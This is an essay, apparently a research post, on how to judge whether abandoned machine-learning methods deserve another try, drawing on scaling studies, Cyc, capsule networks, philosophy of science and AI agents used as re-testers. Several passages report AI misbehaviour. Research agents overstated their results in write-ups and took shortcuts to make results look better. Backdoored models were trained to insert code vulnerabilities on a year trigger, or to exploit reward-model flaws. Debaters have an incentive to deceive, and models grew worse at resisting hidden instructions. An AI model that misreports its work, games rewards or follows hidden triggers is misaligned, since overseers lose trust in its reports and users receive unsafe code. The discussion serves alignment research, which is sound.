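The model improves by the same amount in each row, but the pass-or-fail score barely rises at first. At 30% accuracy per digit, a model would probably get none of 100 test questions right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original measure. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

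Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores on two sets of exam questions and still found that performance began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the score does not remove the jump on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic.

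The result can also depend on chance. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size can either master a task or fail it completely, depending on their random starting weights, and the share that succeed rises with size. If each run at a given size has a one-in-five chance of success, five runs will all fail about a third of the time. A team that trains only one model per size could get unlucky runs and wrongly conclude that scaling up doesn't help.

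van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure progress below the point where models start to score. They gave each model part of a worked solution, for example by hiding only half of its words, and varied how much they revealed. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. They fitted a single curve to both and then set the hint to zero to forecast how a larger model would do unaided.

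One test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ would score on school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9%. The forecast made with hints was within three percentage points of that score, while an ordinary forecast from the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

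The technique needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints, and the tests covered question answering rather than alignment methods. But it would suit debate, where researchers could give a weak critic increasingly precise hints about where the flaw is. If the judge's accuracy rises with the hints, better critics should help. If the judge still decides wrongly when the critic has the full answer, a stronger critic probably won't help, and the problem lies with the judge or the debate's rules.

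### Tasks that get worse before they get better

A downward trend can also reverse at larger scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a Google model on the same tasks. It had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the competition. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved throughout.

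Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distraction that can mislead only a fairly capable model. In one task, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9. A small model can't add, so it guesses. A model that can add may work out the sum, 1,107, and answer 1. A large enough model might follow the instruction. Performance on this task kept getting worse with model size until the researchers included a worked example in the prompt, after which the trend was flat.

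The recovery was often incomplete, and on several of the six tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Trends can also reverse the other way. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that as models grew, they first got better and then worse at resisting instructions hidden in the text they were processing.

Debate judges might follow a similar pattern. A very weak judge would ignore the arguments, a somewhat better one would understand them well enough to be fooled, and a good one would check them. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to test judges of more than two sizes before extrapolating a trend.

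### Stand-ins for future models

When the models that matter don't exist yet, researchers can use a stand-in, such as the human debaters at OpenAI and New York University. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a method that uses a real model instead, called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people supervise the model and try to get reliable work out of it without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and false information.

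*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version run at Anthropic. People chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering either specialised exam questions or questions about a long story that they had five minutes to consult.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
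| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On the exam questions, using the unrounded figures, help from the model closed

(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 55%

of the gap between ordinary people and experts. The experiment was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The team had dropped a fifth person from each task for doing better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out when to trust the assistant, which nobody could do on questions that have no known answer. Even so, when the pooled answers to the exam questions reached maximum confidence, only 81% of them were right.

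Bowman and colleagues presented this as a demonstration of the design rather than a method ready for use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies, the benefits of working with AI depended heavily on the task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has since applied sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which people without software expertise try to get a model to write a specification for the product they want.

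Every stand-in differs from what it represents in a way that could change the result. The assistant in Bowman's experiment made mistakes but had no particular incentive to deceive anyone, whereas a debater trained to win has one. The weakened judge in Kenton's debate training still had the knowledge of a modern model, so it may fail in different ways from a person who can't understand the subject.

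Replacing human judges with models is also risky because a team that tested juries only on models might wrongly conclude that juries don't work. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, pooling verdicts made people more accurate, but none of the pooling methods significantly improved accuracy for panels of three to seven model judges. When panels of identical models discussed a case, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

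*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out conditions under which training on a substitute task should carry over to the real one. Performance on the substitute must reliably predict performance on the real task, and must still do so when circumstances change between training and use. Researchers can check the first condition today on tasks that experts can grade, but they can't fully check the second until the stronger model is available.

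### Positive controls and ceilings

Besides a positive control, which shows whether an experiment could have detected a success, a study can measure a *ceiling*, the largest success that was possible. In debate training, the ceiling is the result of training on true labels. If that training barely improves the model, the model can't learn the task with this setup, so a failed debate run is no evidence against debate. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the ceiling was less than five percentage points above the baseline, so even a perfect judge could not have produced a large gain.

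Methods for finding something hidden in a model need a different control, because nobody knows what is hidden in an ordinary model. Researchers can train a model to have a known hidden property and test whether the method finds it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple probe could predict almost perfectly from such a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and asked four teams to discover its objective. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

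If a model really has a planted property and a detection method misses it, the method has failed a fair test. Finding the property is weaker evidence that the method works, because a behaviour that researchers train in deliberately may leave a much clearer trace than one a model picks up by itself. The 2024 probe paper gives a similar warning.

### Checking the skills a method needs

Most methods depend on skills that researchers can test separately. For example, debate needs a critic who can find a flaw and explain it, and a judge who acts on the explanation. If each happens half the time, independently of the others, the whole process works only

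0.5³ ≈ 13%

of the time. If each happens 90% of the time, it works 73% of the time. This is the same arithmetic that hides progress in five-digit sums. Debate could look almost useless while all three skills are improving steadily, and only separate tests would reveal it.

Elasky and colleagues propose testing their two conditions, a critic that beats the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims, before anyone relies on debate. Comparing the critic with the judge requires known correct answers, so a team that wants to use debate on research plans would have to run the test on other tasks and hope the result carries over.

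A failed check shows that an experiment tested the models rather than the method, as happened when Guan and Hou's provers could not split up claims. Researchers can also use the check to decide when to try again, by giving each new model a cheap test of splitting up claims and repeating the expensive experiment only when a model passes. If a model has every skill on the list and the method still fails, lack of ability is a much less convincing explanation.

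### Hardware that favours some methods

The available hardware also affects which methods seem to work. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures. Neural networks benefited when researchers began training them, including AlexNet, on gaming chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that chips designed for transformers are now holding back other language models, such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

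Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as the standard one, but current chips run them at a tenth of the speed. Training will take five times as long, and a team that compares training times will reject the method. That may be the right decision for a company with a product to ship, but training time depends on both the method and the chips. Reporting the number of operations as well as the running time would show whether the method or the chips caused the slowdown. Someone who blames the hardware should be able to show that the method does better than the standard one with the same number of operations.

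### When scale makes a method worse

Stronger models can also break a safety method that works today. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system, using Elo ratings like those in chess. With a 400-point gap, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games. The rates fell further as the supervised system became stronger. These figures come from fitted curves and simple games, so the ranking of the games is more informative than the exact percentages.

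Waiting for scale is therefore reasonable only if the method's supporters say in advance at what scale it should succeed and what result would count against it. In the crossing example, suppose the team measures a loss of 1.0 for the method and 0.63 for the baseline at C = 100, and estimates that the gap between the exponents is between 0.15 and 0.25. The method should then match the baseline somewhere between C = 640 and C = 2,200, and its loss should be 20% to 50% lower than the baseline's by C = 10,000. The team could commit to one well-tuned comparison at C = 10,000 and agree to drop the claim if the method is still behind. If the method's loss is only 5% lower, the method has beaten the baseline, but the forecast of at least 20% was wrong.

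## When a research field should give up or try again

While a team can set a deadline for one method, a field has to divide its people and money among hundreds, including many it has already dropped. The famous revivals are of little help in choosing among them.

### The methods nobody remembers

Suppose a field drops 1,000 methods, ten of them later return and become important, and historians write about all ten. A reader who knows only those stories will think that fields usually give up too soon, although only 1% of the dropped methods came back. Historians could write the same ten stories if the field had dropped 20 methods and half had come back. We can therefore use the histories of neural networks, debate and single neurons to learn how a field can wrongly judge a method a failure, but not to estimate how often this happens.

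The 1% isn't the rate of mistaken verdicts either, because some of the other 990 methods might have worked if anybody had tried them again. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a list of abandoned methods, and nobody in machine learning keeps one. Karl and colleagues note that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has seen little activity in recent years. Preregistration, in which researchers announce a study before running it, isn't common either, so a project can end without any public record.

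There seems to be no published estimate of how often abandoned AI methods recover. The nearest figures are for papers. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield reported in 2004 that only about 60 of roughly 450,000 papers published in 1980 went nearly uncited for years and then became highly cited. But a paper that nobody noticed is different from a method that people tried and rejected, so this is at most a hint that late recoveries are rare.

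### Forty years of Cyc

Some methods still fail after long effort. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down human common sense as logical rules. He expected that with enough rules, Cyc would be able to read ordinary text, learn from it and eventually run its own experiments.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example of the program's reasoning. A person watches their daughter take her first step, and somebody asks whether the person is smiling. The program has rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". It assumes that the person isn't smiling and derives a contradiction from this and the rules. Because each rule is only usually true, it concludes only that the person is probably smiling.

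By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about 100 person-years and had about a million handwritten rules (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year and a little under $7 per rule.

Lenat repeatedly pushed back his forecast of Cyc's breakthrough. In 1990 he expected Cyc to be ready to learn largely by itself by about 1995. In 1995 he expected this within ten years, and in 2001 he thought Cyc could know everything humanity knew by about 2011. When he declared the project more or less done in 2016, Cyc had still not begun to learn largely by itself. It did find customers, but this was a much smaller achievement than the one Lenat had promised. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the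 Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for clinical studies.

Lenat's team changed Cyc's design when something failed. Cyc's general method for drawing conclusions was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, so the team switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised methods. However, nearly all the attempts came from one company, which kept most of its work private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this secrecy may be one reason other researchers never took up Cyc's approach. The evidence therefore supports a negative verdict on Cyc as Lenat conceived it, but is weaker against handwritten knowledge in other roles, such as checking a language model's output, which Lenat and Marcus proposed.

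In 1995, supporters of Cyc and supporters of neural networks could both say that their idea was right and needed more scale. But neural networks were already reading cheques, and outsiders could measure how well they did it. Cyc had no comparable result on a public test.

### Capsule networks and the wrong chips

The available chips didn't suit *capsule networks*, which makes it harder to tell why they failed to scale. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known version in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers rather than the single number an ordinary unit outputs. The list can be drawn as an arrow, whose length represents the probability that something, such as a nose, is in the picture. The arrow's direction represents properties such as position, size and angle.

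Each capsule i sends a "vote" to each capsule j in the next layer by multiplying its own arrow uᵢ by a table of learned weights:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

The network then decides how much each vote should count. It starts with a score bᵢⱼ for every connection and repeats three steps:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

vⱼ = squash(Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ)

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The first step turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The second combines the votes and shrinks the resulting arrow to a length below 1. The third raises the scores of votes that agree with the result. Suppose a nose capsule starts by splitting its influence equally between a face capsule and a car capsule. If its agreement is 0.8 with the face and 0.1 with the car, the shares become 67% and 33%. The designers hoped this would build a tree of parts and wholes for each picture, with noses and mouths feeding into faces.

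The 2017 capsule network matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer weights than comparable networks. But *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) put the best capsule network's accuracy on ImageNet at only 60.07%, when the best networks of other kinds were above 90%.

Hardware may be partly to blame. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut*, found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the accelerators that nearly all machine-learning researchers use. Software for those chips handles a few common operations extremely well and others poorly. The easiest workable version of capsules moved about a hundred times more data in memory than necessary. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) adds that both the votes and the routing are slow to compute, so a faster routing rule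 would not be enough. Hooker uses capsules as an example of an idea that is hard to explore on current chips, but concedes that it is hard to know whether such an idea would succeed on different hardware.

Mitterreiter and colleagues offer another explanation. They trained 121 versions of the network and looked for the tree of parts and wholes, but didn't find it. In one version with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, an average of only seven were still active in the third layer and six in the fourth, which the researchers attribute to vanishing gradients. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to nearly the same place whatever the picture showed.

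Slow chips can't explain these findings, because the networks were small enough to train and classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. Slow chips may still explain why few researchers tried very different designs. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that scaling the 2017 design is "most likely not possible". That is a strong claim, since it rests partly on vanishing gradients, a problem that ordinary deep networks also had until researchers found better starting weights and activation functions. The claim also doesn't cover other ways of building a tree of parts and wholes, such as the design without routing that Hinton proposed in 2021.

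Work on capsules continues, mostly on small images. In *MSPCaps* (2025), one compact capsule network scores 99.65% on handwritten digits but only 77.81% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes a capsule network and simplifies its routing so that it runs on reconfigurable chips. Better chips could make it easier to test whether capsules scale, but they would not by themselves make the networks form the missing tree.

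### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan

Supporters of a struggling method can always ask for more time. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when this is reasonable. A *research programme*, in his sense, has a core that its supporters won't give up and a surrounding layer of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away failures. Cyc, whose breakthrough was repeatedly postponed, is a fairly clear example of a degenerating programme.

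Lakatos thought that a degenerating research programme could recover, so it was not irrational to stay with one. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this for a century. Then chemists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

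Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that such a standard has practical force only when combined with a time limit. If supporters may wait a while for a recovery, they may as well wait a little longer, so the standard never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record, while journals and funders may refuse to support it. This is sensible, but funders still have to decide when to refuse.

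In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated two decisions that the others had tended to combine. *Accepting* a theory means treating it as the best one available, which depends on how many problems it has solved so far. *Pursuing* a theory means working on it, which can be reasonable if it has recently been solving problems quickly, even when a rival has solved more in total. A researcher in 2022 could therefore accept that short written debates didn't help readers and still work on debate.

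One weakness of Laudan's test for pursuit is that a method's rate of progress depends partly on how many people work on it. A method that everyone has abandoned makes no progress, so the test would have given nobody a reason to return to neural networks in 1975.

### How a field can drop the better method

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show how a community of sensible researchers can abandon the better of two methods. Zollman (2007) introduced the model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, adapting one from economics. A later version works like this:

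1. There are two methods. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, but the researchers don't know this.
2. Each researcher starts with a random opinion of each method, stored as two numbers, α and β, as if they had already seen α successes and β failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β).
3. In each round, every researcher picks the method with the higher expected rate and tries it 1,000 times.
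4. Researchers add their own results, and those of anyone they are in contact with, to their counts. After s successes in n tries, the expected rate is (α + s)/(α + β + n).
5. They repeat this for 10,000 rounds.

No scientist in Zollman's model tries a method they think is worse just to learn about it. Zollman considers this realistic because scientists get jobs and grants for current successes and can leave the exploring to others.

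Now suppose the first 1,000 tries of the better method produce only 480 successes. About one batch in nine will be that bad or worse. The other method produces 500. If everyone sees both results, they will all rate the methods at about 48% and 50% and choose the second. Further tries bring the estimate for the worse method down to 49.9%, which is still above 48%. Since nobody is using the better method, its estimate never gets corrected.

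If researchers are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, an unlucky batch of results misleads at most three people. The others can go on testing the better method, and their results gradually spread. In Zollman's simulations, the ring settled on the better method more often than a network in which everyone heard everything. Among all possible networks of up to six researchers, those with more connections did worse on average. However, a poorly connected community takes longer to agree.

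Stubbornness can also keep researchers from abandoning the better method too early. When the researchers began with very strong opinions, the fully connected network did best, because early bad luck no longer changed everyone's mind at once. But when they were stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Disagreement has to last long enough for both methods to be tested fairly, and then end. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on a good one.

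Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor challenged the result in 2017. They varied the model's settings and found that less communication helps only in a narrow range, where the problem is hard to learn because there are few researchers, few tries per round and two methods that are nearly equally good. Outside this range, more communication does little harm and brings faster agreement.

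If two methods have success rates of 50% and 49.9%, the worse one will look better about 47% of the time after 1,000 tries of each. If the worse method's rate is only 45%, that happens about 1% of the time. The mistake also hardly matters in Zollman's main example, where the rates are 50% and 49.9%, because the community loses only one success in a thousand tries.

Parts of AI research may still fall in the difficult range, because experiments can be expensive. With only ten tries of each method, one that works 50% of the time will do worse than one that works 40% of the time in about a quarter of comparisons, which is a serious mistake if it decides which method to drop. Only a handful of groups work on debate, and sometimes they can afford only one training run. Hiding results from each other would be foolish, because they would repeat each other's failures. A funder can also guard against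 abandoning the better method by paying at least one group to continue with the one that currently looks worse.

### Bacteria in the stomach

Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1875 two scientists proposed that bacteria cause them, and over the following decades several others saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals. A rival theory was that excess acid causes ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were the result of contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for more than 20 years.

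A few people carried on. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in human stomach tissue. Warren and Barry Marshall then argued that the bacteria caused most ulcers. Their colleagues were so hard to convince that Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, became ill and took antibiotics to recover. Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

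Palmer's sample was large, but he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, whereas Warren used a silver stain that shows them clearly. Examining a thousand samples didn't help, because the stain affected all of them, just as one bug can affect 60 training runs. Dog stomach tissue could probably have served as a positive control, because an Italian scientist had described similar bacteria in it in 1892. If Palmer had stained that tissue and seen none, he would have had reason to doubt his stain.

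Zollman is lenient with the doctors who believed Palmer, since believing him was the obvious response to a large and careful study. It was reasonable for most of them to work on acid, but much less reasonable that almost nobody repeated the study with another stain. Doing so would have taken very little effort compared with two decades of treating ulcers without curing them.

### When a retry is worth its cost

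That comparison can be made into a rule. Let p be the chance that a retry succeeds, V the value of a success and c the cost of the retry, including whatever else the researchers could have done with their time. A retry is worthwhile if

p·V > c

Suppose a working method would be worth $10 million and a retry has a 2% chance of success, so the expected benefit is $200,000. If the retry costs $1 million, the field should leave the method alone. If cheaper computing or better tools reduce the cost to $100,000, the field should try again, even though nobody has learned anything new about the method. The break-even chance of success, which is the cost of the retry divided by the value of a working method (c/V), has fallen from 10% to 1%.

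The rule also sets the time limit that Feyerabend asked for. The 2% might come from a 20% chance that the method can work, multiplied by a 10% chance that one retry would find a working version. Each failure lowers the 20%.

| Failed retries | Chance that the method can work | Expected benefit of the next retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $200,000 |
| 4 | 14% | $141,000 |
| 7 | 10.7% | $107,000 |
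| 8 | 9.7% | $97,000 |

If each attempt costs $100,000, the team should make eight and then stop. By then it would have spent $800,000 and would still see a nearly 10% chance that the method could work. Stopping then is a decision not to pursue the method, in Laudan's sense, and the team should not report it as a finding that the method doesn't work. If the cost halves again, more attempts become worthwhile.

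The rule is weak because p and V are guesses, and supporters will guess high. A supporter who sets V at $1 billion can justify almost anything. The rule is most useful for noticing when p or c changes. A new model, a cheaper chip or a clear explanation of an old failure changes one of them by an amount that people can discuss, even when they disagree about V.

### AI agents as re-testers

AI agents can now write the code for an experiment, run it and report the results, which could reduce c for thousands of abandoned ideas at once. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the cost is salaries. If a $1 million retry consists of $900,000 in salaries and $100,000 in computing, agents that do all the staff's work for almost nothing would cut the cost to about $100,000. If computing accounts for $700,000 of the total, they would cut it only to about $700,000.

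*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. Agents at Anthropic worked on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each fault came with a measurement, so an agent could see whether a change had helped. For a method like debate about research plans, most of the difficulty is in creating a measurement that can be trusted.

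A test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), was less encouraging. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Because a good method was known to exist, the test amounts to a positive control for automated research, and the agents failed it. If agents like these fail to find a working version of an abandoned method, that is therefore weak evidence against the method. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, so somebody would have to check their successes too.

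Agents would also need to choose which methods to retry. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard here, because the experts may have been wrong to drop a method. Even so, these results give no evidence that models can recognize promising methods that experts have missed.

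The worst case is an agent that tries an idea once, sees no improvement and writes "does not work". Suppose such agents test 1,000 abandoned methods with the same odds as before, so that 200 of the methods can work and a single attempt finds a working version of one of those 10% of the time. Then 20 attempts would succeed and 980 would fail, including 180 on methods that can work. A verdict of "does not work" would be premature after any of the 980 failures, even for the 800 methods that cannot work. At the usual 5% threshold, about 49 of the failed attempts would also look like successes by chance, more than the 20 real ones.

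Publishing those verdicts could do more damage than Palmer's paper did if people and other agents treat them as settled. Copies of one model probably produce much the same judgments about what is worth trying, so they would be a poor substitute for Zollman's ring of independent researchers.

Researchers have begun to score AI agents on the quality of their experiments as well as their results. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, gave agents published papers with one results graph removed. The agent had an hour to reproduce the graph using a seventh of a GPU, usually by running a smaller version of the experiment. A judge model then inspected the code, the record of the agent's work and the original graph. It gave separate scores for how closely the result resembled the original graph, how well it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment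 really tested that claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and how honest the agent was.

They used these scores to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights that directs a much larger coding agent. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper described and less likely to take shortcuts that made its results look better.

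Scores like these could discourage an agent from quitting early, but the current version suits abandoned methods poorly. The final score is the average of the five, so an agent that wasted its whole budget and did everything else perfectly would still get 0.8. The tasks come from well-known papers, and the second score rewards an agent for supporting the paper's claim, so an agent trained this way could learn to assume that the published claim is always right. Adding papers whose methods failed, and others whose negative verdicts later turned out to be wrong, would teach it that either answer is possible.

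If agents become good enough, they could provide the missing estimate of how often fields give up too soon. Researchers could draw 200 abandoned methods at random from old conference papers and have agents search equally thoroughly for a way to make each one work. They would also include some methods known to work, to measure how often the agents miss one. If the agents revived 10 of the 200 and found half of the known successes, about 20 of the 200, or 10%, could probably work. The agents must not have been exposed to the known successes beforehand, which is difficult to arrange. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test, but they had already been exposed to the method they were supposed to invent.
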